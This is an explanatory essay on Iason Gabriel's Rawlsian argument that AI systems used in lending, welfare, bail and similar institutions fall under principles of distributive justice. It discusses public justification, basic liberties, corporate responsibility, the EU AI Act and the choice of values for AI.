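# Gabriel's argument that AI belongs to the basic structure of society

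## Rawls's theory of justice and the gap Gabriel set out to fill

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2022) argues that some AI systems are now part of the basic structure of society. John Rawls used this term for a society's main political, legal and economic institutions, taken together as one system that shapes people's life chances. Gabriel concludes that principles of distributive justice, which govern how institutions distribute rights, opportunities, income and other benefits and burdens, apply to those AI systems too. Gabriel, then a staff research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, posted the first version as a preprint in October 2021, and *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, published the essay in spring 2022.

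One of Gabriel's examples is the credit-scoring model, which lenders use to decide who gets a loan. It estimates from a person's financial record how likely that person is to repay. Gabriel relies on Rawls to argue that such a model is closer to a tax code, which citizens may expect to be fair to the worst-off among them, than to a private tool that a bank may build however it likes within the law.

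### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls (1921–2002) published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 and kept revising the theory for the rest of his life. He took the idea of a social contract from Locke, Rousseau and Kant but changed what the contract is about. In *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 1971), the parties agree on principles of justice for the basic structure of society, rather than agreeing to join a particular society or found a government.

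The agreement is imaginary, and Rawls called its setting the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, each citizen has a representative there, and the representatives must agree on one set of principles that they cannot revise later. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides the race, sex, class, wealth, talents and religion of the citizen each one represents, as well as the society's political and economic system and its level of economic development. The representatives do know general facts about human life and the uncontroversial findings of science, including economics and psychology. They also know that resources are moderately scarce and that citizens disagree about how to live.

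The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains why Rawls hides so much from the parties by comparing his theory with Locke's. Locke's contracting parties know everything about themselves. Men with property can therefore hold out for terms that give only them the vote, and everyone else might rationally accept those terms to get the benefits of living under a government. Rawls thought the problem was what the parties knew. If they can't tell which position they will occupy, they can't tailor the principles to favour themselves.

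Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one. Rawls answered that the original position is a way to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to, not a source of obligations. This seems right, but it means that the results carry weight only for someone who shares those convictions. The same condition applies to Gabriel's argument.

Since the representatives don't know what their citizens value, they need some measure of advantage that holds good for almost any plan of life. Rawls's measure is a list of "primary goods":

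- the basic rights and liberties
- freedom of movement and a free choice among many occupations
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the recognition from institutions that gives people a sense of their own worth and the confidence to pursue their plans

### The two principles and their order

Rawls argued that the representatives would choose two principles. *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana* (Freeman, 2024) gives their final wording, paraphrased below.

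1. Everyone has an equal claim to the same full set of basic liberties, such as liberty of conscience, political liberty and the protections of the rule of law. The political liberties must also have their "fair value", so that rich and poor have similar chances to hold office and influence elections.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls named the condition about the least advantaged the difference principle.

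Basic liberties take priority over the second principle, and within that principle, fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. A government may not, for example, exempt university students from a military draft on the ground that educated civilians make the economy more productive. The draft restricts a basic liberty, so its burden must fall equally on everyone able to serve, even if the economy grows more slowly.

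Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have roughly the same prospects, whatever family they come from. This goes well beyond a ban on discrimination. If talent and motivation are spread evenly across social classes, about a quarter of the people in any broad type of occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families, and about a quarter from the richest.

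The difference principle is easiest to see with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four hypothetical economies by the average lifetime income of three groups:

| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

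On the encyclopedia's reading, the just choice is C, where the poorest group does best. Strict equality in A leaves everyone poorer than they need be, and the much larger total in D comes partly at the expense of the poorest. Freeman, however, reads the difference principle as a principle of reciprocity, under which a democracy may decide how much inequality to allow, provided that the least advantaged do as well as they can at that level. That seems to leave B open to voters who prefer a more equal society, while still ruling out D. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana, the legal scholars Freeman is answering, hold that the principle maximizes the absolute position of the poorest, and Freeman concedes that some of Rawls's remarks suggest this reading.

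The main rival to these principles that Rawls considered was average utilitarianism, which holds that institutions should be arranged to produce the highest average welfare. He argued that a representative would not risk choosing it, because a society can sometimes raise the average by restricting the religious or political freedom of a weak minority, and any given citizen might belong to that minority. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed and thought that rational parties behind a veil would choose average utility. The dispute continues, and anyone who sides with Harsanyi could accept that AI belongs to the basic structure and still reject the egalitarian standards that Gabriel wants to apply to it.

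### Why justice applies to the basic structure

Rawls designed his two principles of justice only for the basic structure of society, because he thought the right principle for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Utilitarians, by contrast, apply one principle to constitutions, companies and private conduct alike. Rawls defined the basic structure as the arrangement of a society's main institutions into a single system, which gives people their rights and duties and divides the gains from cooperation. He listed its contents as the political constitution, legally recognized forms of property, the organization of the economy and the nature of the family, and did not include technology.

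These institutions need a special justification because they influence what citizens can expect from life, what they come to want, and what sort of people they become. Hardly anyone can avoid these institutions, and the state backs their rules with force. Most people cannot realistically leave their country, so staying does not amount to consent. Religion also shapes aims and character, but Rawls left it out of the basic structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because societies can and do last without the support of a religion, whereas none could last without rules of property and exchange, some means of settling disputes and making law, and some form of the family.

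People have much more freedom outside the basic structure. Someone deciding which cousin to lend money to need not consider which loan would most help the least advantaged members of society, but the laws of property, contract and taxation that govern the loan must satisfy the difference principle, at least where the contracts serve economic purposes. Gabriel treats this division of labour as valuable in its own right, since citizens of a pluralistic society have different aims and need space to pursue them. The division also explains why it matters so much whether a credit-scoring model belongs to the basic structure. If the model resembles the decision about the cousin, Rawls's principles apply to it only indirectly, through the laws that constrain it.

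Rawls made other simplifying assumptions that matter for anyone borrowing his theory. He assumed a closed society, which people enter by birth and leave by death, with enough resources to meet everyone's basic needs. He also assumed that people generally comply with the principles of justice, so he mostly set aside criminal justice.

### Technology in Rawls and in Marx

Gabriel starts from a complaint by Matthew Le Bui and Safiya Umoja Noble that the evaluation of AI lacks a moral framework of justice. Political theory is the obvious place to look for one, but Gabriel argues that political theorists have mostly either neglected technology or treated it as a kind of fate.

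Gabriel cites Rawls as an example of the neglect of technology, noting that *A Theory of Justice* mentions it only three times. The veil of ignorance hides a society's level of technology from the people choosing its principles, so technology is considered only afterwards, when someone works out what the principles require in particular circumstances. Gabriel finds this odd because the society Rawls has in mind already has functioning courts, a division of labour and the capacity to collect taxes, and so has a definite technical character.

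The number of times Rawls mentions technology is weak evidence that he excluded it from the scope of justice. The point about the veil is stronger but not conclusive, because the veil also hides how rich a society is, and nobody infers that wealth lies outside the scope of justice. Principles chosen in ignorance of technology could still govern it, if someone showed that technology is the kind of thing the principles are for. The evidence Gabriel found therefore suggests that Rawls left technology unaddressed rather than excluded it.

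Marx, by contrast, gave technology a central place. On a prominent reading, which G. A. Cohen defended, the "productive forces" (technology and other means of production, together with labour power) explain a society's economic relations, and those relations explain its laws and politics. The economic relations also explain its moral beliefs, though Cohen emphasized this less. Gabriel worries that, on this view, technology is an outside force that leaves people little to choose. He also worries that moral criticism loses its basis, because the critic's standards may be only the ideology that suits the existing economy.

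Gabriel acknowledges that scholars disagree about this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003), critics fault Cohen for a mechanical model with surprisingly little class struggle in it, and some deny that Marx had a general theory of history. Even in Cohen's version, technology does not come wholly from outside society, since he accepted that capitalism develops the productive forces and argued that it exists when it does because it develops them. The problem about moral criticism is harder to escape, and it probably gives Gabriel a stronger case against this kind of Marxism.

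If these were the only options, calls for justice in AI would seem misplaced, because AI would either fall outside the scope of justice or belong to a process that undercuts moral evaluation before it begins. Gabriel proposes an alternative, and credits Langdon Winner, Andrew Feenberg, Ruha Benjamin and others with key elements of it. He finds neglect of the subject mainly among mainstream liberal theorists.

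Other philosophers within that tradition confirm this. Risse (2023), in *Brave New World*, counts himself a mainstream liberal and reports that such philosophers do not normally discuss technology explicitly because they assume that other topics somehow cover it. In his experience, it is not uncommon to earn a doctorate in political thought without engaging with the main writers in the philosophy of technology. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, similarly argues that computing has transformed how people relate to one another but has barely changed how analytical political philosophers picture social relations. In support, he cites Rawls's view that nobody can select principles for a society without understanding how that society works.

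They differ more over the remedy. Gabriel treats Marx largely as an obstacle, while Risse (2023), in *Learning from the Amish*, takes from the Marxist tradition three senses in which technology is political and argues that Rawlsians have good reason to accept versions of them. It is also unsettled whether technology needs its own political philosophy, separate from the ethics of technology. Sand (2026), in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?*, thinks the best case for one starts from reasonable disagreements that are too urgent to leave unresolved.

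### The argument in steps

Gabriel's alternative starts from the idea that technology and society shape each other. Technologies help determine how large organizations can grow, who counts as an expert and what people aspire to. But people also make technologies, through design, experiment and adoption. The power to steer this process is very unevenly spread, but people are still making choices, and choices with such large social effects are open to moral assessment. One can then set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion.

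1. The basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, that is, practices in which people and technology shape each other's behaviour and so produce stable ways of doing things.
2. AI increasingly shapes some of these systems, including courts, policing, welfare offices and lending.
3. Practices that meet Rawls's grounds for regulation, which concern keeping social conditions fair over time and having profound effects on people's lives, fall under principles of distributive justice.
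4. Some AI systems now meet those grounds.
5. Therefore principles of distributive justice apply to those AI systems.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 answer the objection that software is the wrong sort of thing for a theory of institutions to judge. In Gabriel's view, an algorithm's moral properties come from the social system around it, so a credit-scoring model should be assessed as lenders use it, including its effects on who can borrow and at what price. The same mathematics in a student's homework would raise no question of distributive justice. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024), a paper on teaching ethics to engineers, extends the idea to technology in general, which it treats as part of the basic structure because technology shapes markets, laws and the family. Gabriel's conclusion covers only the AI systems that meet the grounds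 in premise 3. For those, he thinks, justice requires public justification, support for citizens' rights and fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

Gabriel presents this account as preliminary, and he adds in an endnote that rejecting the argument does not show that concerns about justice in AI are baseless. The same systems raise questions of racial justice, criminal justice and historic injustice, and a critic could ground those concerns in other ways. He mentions Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* as one example. In a later paper, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Several of their arguments, such as those from human rights and from the unfairness of where people happen to be born, also do not depend on AI belonging to any society's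 basic structure.

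## Deciding whether an AI system falls under principles of justice

Gabriel's essay implies a procedure for deciding which AI systems the argument covers, though it gives no explicit checklist. One first identifies the social practice in which an organization uses the system, such as lending or granting bail, and asks whether the system changes how that practice works or merely assists the people in it. If it changes the practice, one then applies Rawls's two grounds for regulation as tests. The background justice test concerns keeping social conditions fair over time, and the profound effects test concerns the practice's influence on people's life chances.

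### Changing a practice or assisting it

Gabriel argues that introducing AI into a practice changes the practice itself. Officials and lenders adjust their behaviour to what the software recommends, and this changes how the practice distributes benefits and burdens. His examples include algorithms that help determine who gets parole, public housing or a mortgage, which families child services contact, and which job openings people see.

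This is plausible for those examples but not for every piece of software in a bank or a court. A spelling checker that a loan officer uses on letters presumably doesn't affect justice. One way to apply the test is to imagine replacing the system with another that does the same job, and ask whether different people would then get loans, or get them on different terms. Even a tool as simple as a court's transcription software can matter, because if it makes more mistakes with some accents, it may affect whom the judge believes.

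An AI system can fall under principles of justice even when a human makes the final decision. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) discusses COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge still passed the sentence, but neither the court nor the defendant could see the grounds for the program's recommendation. ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the program was fair by a different measure. Westerstrand points out that a private company had in effect chosen what fairness would mean in a courtroom.

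### Working through a credit-scoring model

A credit-scoring model clearly changes the practice of consumer lending, since a different model would mean different borrowers and different prices.

The model can also change the thing it measures. Gabriel takes this point from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who contrasts credit scoring with an engineer's study of a bridge, which has no effect on the bridge. A lender who labels a customer a risk charges that customer more, which makes default more likely. Suppose two people with the same income each borrow $10,000 over five years, and the model rates only one of them as risky. The borrower rated safe pays 6% interest, or about $193 a month, while the one rated risky pays 18%, or about $254. The extra $61 a month makes the second borrower more likely to miss a payment. A missed payment goes on the borrower's record, lowers the next score and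 seems to confirm the original prediction.

The background justice test concerns the combined effect of many loans, each of which may be a fair bargain between consenting adults. Rawls worried that fair bargains can add up to a distribution in which some people are so badly off that they have to accept whatever the rich offer, and their consent no longer means much. Credit scores make people's future opportunities depend on their past choices, so they affect how unequal the distribution becomes. Gabriel concludes that they could compound inequality unless their use follows principles of distributive justice.

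Gabriel first describes this ground as covering institutions that are necessary to maintain background justice. Taxation and welfare fit that description, but credit scoring looks more like one of the market processes they exist to correct. A Rawlsian could say that the state should leave lenders free within the law and correct the results afterwards. Gabriel also gives a broader version, which covers any practice that, without regulation, would let individual choices build up into inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. Credit scoring fits this version, but so do house prices and wages, and Rawls did not apply the difference principle to each sale or job offer. Gabriel therefore needs a reason to treat scoring differently. The best one is probably that a scoring model is a general rule that lenders apply to very large numbers of people, so it resembles a tax schedule more than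 a private bargain.

The profound effects condition is easier to meet. Gabriel says a practice can have such effects by setting the terms on which people share in the benefits of social cooperation, shaping their goals and aspirations, or determining when they face the coercive power of the state. Credit matters mostly in the first way, since it affects who can buy a home or start a business. But Westerstrand concedes that "profound" has no clear definition and that there are no metrics for how profound an impact is, so borderline cases require judgement. A credit model for mortgages would seem to meet the condition, while one for small furniture loans might not.

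### Welfare and bail

Software that determines welfare eligibility is a clearer case than credit scoring, because welfare is one of the institutions that maintain background justice. The software's effects are also plainly profound. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, who writes that such systems determine whose food subsidies end and how much healthcare a person can claim. He also cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who describes a feedback loop in which poor people have to hand over more data to get benefits and are then singled out for suspicion because of that data. Westerstrand gives the example of the Dutch tax office, which used a biased algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and falsely accused families who were already in a precarious position and could not take their claims to another office.

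Bail tools clearly have profound effects, since they affect a person's liberty, but their link to background justice is weaker. Gabriel says that all the systems he has discussed meet both grounds, yet he lists social services, credit and insurance as the areas where algorithms now affect background justice, and leaves out bail and policing. One could argue that people lose their jobs when they are jailed, which adds to existing disadvantage. But this argument may be unnecessary, because courts are part of the political constitution, which Rawls placed in the basic structure from the start. The main open question about a bail tool is therefore whether it changes how the courts work.

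### From the practice to the tool

Even if principles of justice apply to lending as a whole, they don't automatically apply to a model used in lending. A tax system, for example, can be fair even if it includes a sales tax that would be unfair to the poor by itself, as long as other taxes and benefits make up for it. Gabriel answers that people and technology jointly constitute the practice. The scoring model is now part of lending, so nobody can judge lending properly while ignoring the model.

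This answer supports the conclusion that a society cannot call its lending just without examining the models lenders use, and that whoever chooses between models should consider how each would affect lending. But it does not show that every model must satisfy the difference principle on its own. A strict model might be acceptable alongside a public loan fund for the people it excludes, and a generous one might do harm if the lender also collects debts aggressively. Gabriel's wording is compatible with the more modest conclusion, since he writes only that the design, development and deployment of AI "potentially interface" with principles of justice.

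### Search engines, recommender systems and the two grounds

Gabriel is less certain about AI outside the main social and economic institutions. He thinks search engines probably meet the profound effects condition, because they influence what people believe, individually and collectively. Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products a website shows each user, may also shape people's desires and how they see themselves. But he doubts that these systems play the right kind of role in background justice, which concerns whether a society can continue over time while its members remain able to give meaningful consent. He therefore calls attempts to extend principles of justice to them "somewhat inconclusive".

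That verdict is hard to reconcile with how he introduces the two grounds. He presents each as a reason for applying principles of justice, and he ends his discussion of profound effects by saying the stakes are high enough to invoke those principles. If profound effects were sufficient, search engines that have them would qualify, whatever their role in background justice. So in practice Gabriel seems to require both grounds, or at least to want both before he is confident.

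Rawls left religion out of the basic structure despite its profound effects, so a follower of Rawls cannot treat profound effects alone as enough. Background justice, the other ground, may be enough by itself. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Michelson 2023) discusses algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any company agreeing to it. Economists have studied this mainly in simulations. If it happened with essential goods, each purchase would cost only slightly more, but over the years the practice could move a lot of money from poor households to shareholders. That seems to be a matter of distributive justice even though no single purchase has a profound effect on anyone. Someone might reply that the total effect is itself profound, but then the two grounds overlap more than Gabriel's presentation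 suggests.

One could also argue that search engines affect background justice, because people who cannot find reliable information cannot meaningfully consent to their institutions. The same argument applies to newspapers and broadcasters, which Rawls did not count as part of the basic structure. Anyone who makes it therefore has to go beyond Rawls or explain why search is different.

The type of technology does not settle whether an AI system falls under principles of justice. Gabriel groups job-recommendation engines with credit and welfare systems because these engines help determine who sees which opportunities. The same ranking method might therefore fall under principles of justice when it orders job adverts but not when it orders music videos.

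### General AI assistants

Most of Gabriel's examples are systems with a fairly definite purpose, unlike general AI assistants. ChatGPT, the first such assistant to reach a mass public, came out several months after the essay. People use the same assistant to plan a holiday, write a job application or ask about a medical symptom, so there is no single practice to examine. The procedure works better when applied to particular uses. If a welfare office relies on an assistant to recommend which claims to reject, the assistant serves the same function as the older eligibility software, and the same principles apply. They probably don't apply when a tenant uses it to word a letter to a landlord.

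The case for counting AI assistants as part of the basic structure would be stronger if people came to depend on them to find work or deal with public offices, and if those who could afford a better assistant gained a little each time. Small advantages would then accumulate, which background institutions are supposed to prevent. Whether this is happening is an empirical question that Gabriel's essay cannot settle. Wide use alone would not be enough, since almost everyone uses a calculator and nobody thinks calculators belong to the basic structure. Gabriel's doubts about search engines also apply to assistants, at least where people use them to find information. Westerstrand has fewer doubts and includes chatbots among the systems whose providers should take responsibility for social justice.

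### Whether private companies belong to the basic structure

Private companies make or run many of these systems, and Rawls's position on companies was unclear. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013) write in *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state* that he counted ownership of the means of production as part of the basic structure and hinted that corporate governance might belong there too, but mostly treated firms as voluntary associations, like universities. Whether an AI system belongs to the basic structure depends largely on what makes anything part of it. The title of Abizadeh (2007), *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, lists three possible criteria.

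In *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, Singer (2015) excludes corporations from the basic structure. He emphasizes legal coercion and freedom of association, and thinks that the institutions of the basic structure should regulate businesses from above. However, he regards Rawls's inability to address the corporation as a weakness. Replying in *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?*, Blanc (2016) doubts that employees' freedom to leave a company settles the matter, and adds that corporate governance might legally coerce citizens even if it does not coerce employees.

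Blanc and Al-Amoudi would include some corporate practices and rules in the basic structure. They hold that something belongs to it if and only if it inescapably affects the primary goods that people can expect in some social position they did not choose. For income and wealth, only the position of the worst-off counts. Most business decisions fail this test because customers can switch suppliers and workers can change jobs. Blanc and Al-Amoudi think that Rawls could ignore companies because he assumed a strong welfare state, and that its decline since the 1970s is a reason to reconsider whether companies belong. They also criticize Freeman's narrower criterion, which limits the basic structure to what productive cooperation requires, because it excludes new practices that grow until they affect the distribution of primary goods. This criticism is useful for thinking about AI because few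 of the relevant practices existed when Rawls was writing.

Their criterion distinguishes a single lender from the lending industry. Someone rejected by one bank can apply to another and so escape the effects of the first bank's model. If nearly all lenders buy the same score, or train their models on the same records, applying elsewhere will not help. By the same reasoning, a dominant search engine such as Google's is a stronger candidate for falling under principles of justice than an assistant with several close rivals.

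In *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics*, Berkey (2020) rejects the view that justice binds corporations only if they are part of the basic structure. He is more concerned with how their behaviour affects people's economic and social conditions. Westerstrand objects that this stretches Rawls's theory too far, since Rawls meant his principles only for the basic structure. The objection seems fair as a reading of Rawls, but it does not show that Berkey is wrong about what companies owe people.

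Westerstrand argues that technology providers do belong to the basic structure, because their systems have profound effects and the companies hold power over them. Social media companies can delete posts and ban users, and at one point Facebook rejected the word "Palestinian" when people created a new page, though it accepted "Israeli" and "Afghan". She adds that regulation alone is not enough, because regulators often learn what complex systems do only after companies release them, and technology companies lobbied heavily over the European Union's AI Act. She also rejects limiting the basic structure to institutions with legal power, since Rawls included the family, which makes no laws.

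The evidence about lobbying also supports an objection, because a company that resists binding rules seems unlikely to accept demanding duties of justice voluntarily. Westerstrand answers that ethical conduct can be good for business and cites research linking it to innovation and customer trust, but this gives a company no reason to act justly when justice would cost it money. Blanc and Al-Amoudi avoid this problem because they would rely on legislatures, rather than the conscience of managers, to correct the unfair effects.

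Gabriel may not need to decide whether private companies belong to the basic structure, because his argument is about practices and the AI systems within them. A legislature could hold every bail tool to principles of justice without deciding whether Northpointe is part of that structure. The dispute matters more in lending, where private companies run the practice itself. It also matters more when asking whether companies have duties of justice beyond obeying just laws.

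### Individual conduct and duties of deployment

Some critics think that Rawls's focus on institutions asks too little of individuals. G. A. Cohen argued that principles of distributive justice also apply to the choices that the law leaves open, as Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009) explains. Susan Moller Okin argued that Rawls overlooked injustice to women within the family. Michelson uses both criticisms against machine-learning researchers who take their idea of fairness from Rawls. He thinks that problems such as predicting reoffending are too specific for principles designed for a whole society, and prefers theories of "local justice", in which hiring, parole and other areas of life each have their own principles.

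This objection has less force against Gabriel than against researchers who try to turn Rawls into a formula, because Gabriel starts from the role a tool plays in a major institution. But Michelson does have a point, because we can know that a bail tool falls under principles of justice without knowing which of its errors are worst. Principles specific to bail might help us determine that.

Gabriel also argues that justice constrains AI outside the basic structure. Rawls held that principles of justice place "essential restrictions" on all other activities. Society must organize the media, for example, in a way that protects the fair value of the political liberties. Gabriel infers that any public deployment of AI must at least be compatible with these principles. He adds that everyone has a duty to support institutions that make fair cooperation possible. For groups that create new technologies,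 he thinks this plausibly becomes a set of "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not subvert them. A company whose recommender system spread false information about where to vote would presumably breach these duties, even if recommender systems are not part of the basic structure.

This goes only part of the way towards Cohen's position. Suppose a company could sell a tutoring program cheaply to poor families but chooses to sell it to rich ones at a higher price. That choice subverts no institution. Cohen would see it as a matter of justice, while a Rawlsian would normally leave the company free to make it, provided that the laws on property, taxation and schooling are just. Where those laws are unjust, the Rawlsian answer is less clear, because Rawls assumed that fair institutions were already in place when he gave private actors this freedom.

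## Public justification, basic liberties and the choice of values for AI

Gabriel thinks that when an AI system falls under principles of justice, the people who build and use it owe the public an account of it. He takes this from Rawls's publicity condition, which requires that citizens be able to know and accept the grounds on which their major institutions operate. Rawls imposed the condition partly because the state enforces these institutions' rules and partly because the institutions shape people's character and aims.

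People can know a rule without having reason to accept it. If a government reserved public housing for members of one church, publishing the rule would not give people of other faiths a reason to accept it. Gabriel therefore asks for public reason, which means justification by reasons that citizens with different moral and religious views can all accept. On his view, anyone who uses AI in a major institution must offer a public rationale for doing so. Developers and deployers should also test the system before deployment and explain in nontechnical language how well it performs.

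### What a lender would have to disclose

The credit-scoring model suggests what these duties involve, though Gabriel doesn't work through an example. The lender would have to say what the model predicts, what kinds of information it uses, what score an applicant needs and how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model rejects 300 applicants, and testing suggests that 240 of them would have repaid. Most people could understand that result and argue about whether avoiding 60 bad loans justifies turning away 240 good borrowers. Lenders normally don't learn whether the people they reject would have repaid, so the lender would have to estimate the number, for example by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject.

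None of this requires the lender to publish its code. Companies often treat training data and the design of their algorithms as trade secrets, and Rawls asked for publicity only "so far as practical measures allow". Secrecy about error rates would be much harder to defend. Competition gives companies little reason to disclose error rates voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it.

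A rejected applicant may also want to know why the model rejected her in particular. Gabriel thinks the publicity condition helps justify some demands for explanation, though he doesn't say how detailed an individual explanation must be. Presumably it should be detailed enough for her to spot a mistake in her record, and a report on the model's average performance wouldn't let her do that.

Gabriel holds that purely private goals cannot justify AI in these settings, so a lender could not defend its model only by saying that it raises profit. The lender could argue instead that the model lets it lend to people with short credit histories, or that fewer defaults allow it to charge everyone less. Profit can be part of such an argument, since a bank that keeps losing money will stop lending. But if the model raises profit by identifying customers who rarely compare prices and charging them more,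 it is hard to see how the lender could justify this to those customers. Critics can also check whether a public rationale holds up. If the lender promised more loans for people with short credit histories and few of them got one, its justification would fail.

Rawls probably would not have applied Gabriel's requirement to a bank. He applied public reason mainly to judges, officials, candidates and citizens voting on fundamental political questions. The requirement therefore depends on the disputed claim that privately run lending belongs to the basic structure. Under a more cautious version, the legislature would publicly justify allowing scoring models and decide what lenders must disclose. Borrowers might get much the same information, and lenders would only have to obey the law.

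### The European Union's AI Act

On one reading, the European Union's AI Act partly meets the publicity condition. It classifies AI systems by risk. High-risk systems must pass checks before they go on the market, and a public EU database records them, while some less risky systems are subject to lighter transparency rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use.

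As of late 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply to lenders. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for this group of uses until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026). The whole Act should take effect by August 2028. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules without fixing this.

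Even in 2027 the Act will meet Gabriel's condition only in part. It is mainly about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender will not have to show that borrowers could accept its reasons for using a model, so one that cared only about profit could comply fully.

### Two uses of the basic liberties

Gabriel uses Rawls's first principle partly to condemn bias in how institutions apply their rules, because the principle protects the rule of law, which requires impartial administration. The philosopher Tommie Shelby pointed out that an institution violates this requirement when its officials' racial prejudice frequently distorts how they enforce its rules. Gabriel thinks the standard should be no more lenient when a program that has inherited the bias does the officials' job.

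Suppose the law allows a court to jail only defendants who are likely to flee, and a bail tool overestimates the risk for one group. The court then applies a stricter rule to that group, although nobody has changed the law. Since basic liberties take priority over economic benefits, the court could not defend the tool by showing that it saves money. Shelby's point concerns public institutions, so it fits courts and welfare offices better than banks.

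Gabriel adds that errors by software may be more egregious than human ones, because software has the potential to do better. Probably the best reason to agree is that an agency has less excuse for a program's errors. It can measure them over thousands of past cases before using the program, and can rarely do this with a new official. This reason holds even if a program, which bears no ill will, makes less insulting mistakes than a bigoted official.

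Gabriel also uses the first principle to argue that technology can add to the list of basic liberties. Rawls thought that some liberties, such as freedom of conscience, matter everywhere, but that a complete list depends on a society's circumstances, including its technology. Gabriel thinks it quite possible that privacy now belongs on the list, because AI systems are trained on so much personal data and can predict or influence what people do. He cites the legal scholar Andrei Marmor, who holds that people violate your privacy if they manipulate your surroundings, without adequate justification, so that you have much less control over what you reveal about yourself. A lender would seem to do this if it secretly worked out from an applicant's supermarket purchases that she was pregnant. Gabriel suggests that the basic liberties may also include protection against having one's behaviour manipulated.

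Adding a liberty to the list of basic liberties has a drawback, because no economic gain could then justify restricting it. Rawls warned in *Political Liberalism* that a longer list could weaken the protection of the most essential liberties. A broad right to control one's personal data might rule out credit scoring, even if poor borrowers gained the most from it. A narrower right against covert inference and manipulation would avoid that result.

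Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, accepts the strict priority of basic liberties. Her guidelines oppose manipulation or nudging that reduces people's autonomy, and AI that enables mass surveillance, even when the least advantaged would benefit. She applies this to Apple's plan to scan iPhones for images of child sexual abuse, and says one should first look for ways to protect children without mass surveillance. European law has some similar restrictions. According to the European Commission, bans on harmful AI manipulation and social scoring have applied since February 2025.

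### Who may choose the values

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act on chosen goals or values, which raises the question of which to choose. Gabriel writes that within the basic structure, the right goal "is not an open question". Welfare software, for example, has to serve the principles of justice that already govern welfare. The company that builds it may not decide for itself that the software should minimize spending or favour families whose way of life the company admires.

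Gabriel accepts that the principles may conflict, and that someone still has to turn them into guidelines for engineers and officials. A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about justice itself. A libertarian who believes that people are entitled to whatever they gain through voluntary exchange will reject the difference principle. In his later work, Rawls accepted that his own conception of justice was only one of several liberal conceptions that reasonable citizens could support. If so, a requirement to design AI for the greatest benefit of the worst-off may fail the test of public reason.

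Gabriel could reply that all these liberal conceptions protect basic liberties, opportunities and an adequate share of resources. These shared commitments would still prevent developers from picking whatever values they like. But the choice between the remaining conceptions would be left to democratic politics, so the goal of alignment would be more open than Gabriel's sentence suggests.

Gabriel does not leave the choice entirely to companies, even outside the basic structure. He follows Langdon Winner, who argued that when a technology has a great enough impact, citizens are entitled to be consulted and to influence decisions about it. Otherwise private actors would have too much control over everyone's future. One objection is that this would crowd out private experiments, since people would have to defend anything new to the public before trying it. Gabriel answers that people are freer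 when society regulates the practices that could interfere with their liberty than when it exempts as many practices as possible from justification.

The answer works well for a search engine that hundreds of millions of people already use. It is weaker for a new product, because nobody knows yet how great its impact will be. If developers must justify everything that might become important, the objection stands, but if they must justify only what has already become important, the justification may come too late for the public to change much. A sensible compromise might tie the duty to scale, so that a small trial needs little justification and a national launch needs much more.

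### Gabriel's later work on fair procedures

Before he wrote about the basic structure, Gabriel took a different approach to the choice of values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true ones. His later work returns to this idea.

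In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested one possible procedure in five studies with 2,508 participants. In the scenario, a group harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant, and some members had dense fields while others had sparse ones. Participants chose a principle for the assistant, either to help mainly in the dense fields, which would raise the total harvest, or to prioritize the worst-off. Those who chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position, prioritized the worst-off more often than those who knew it, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection.

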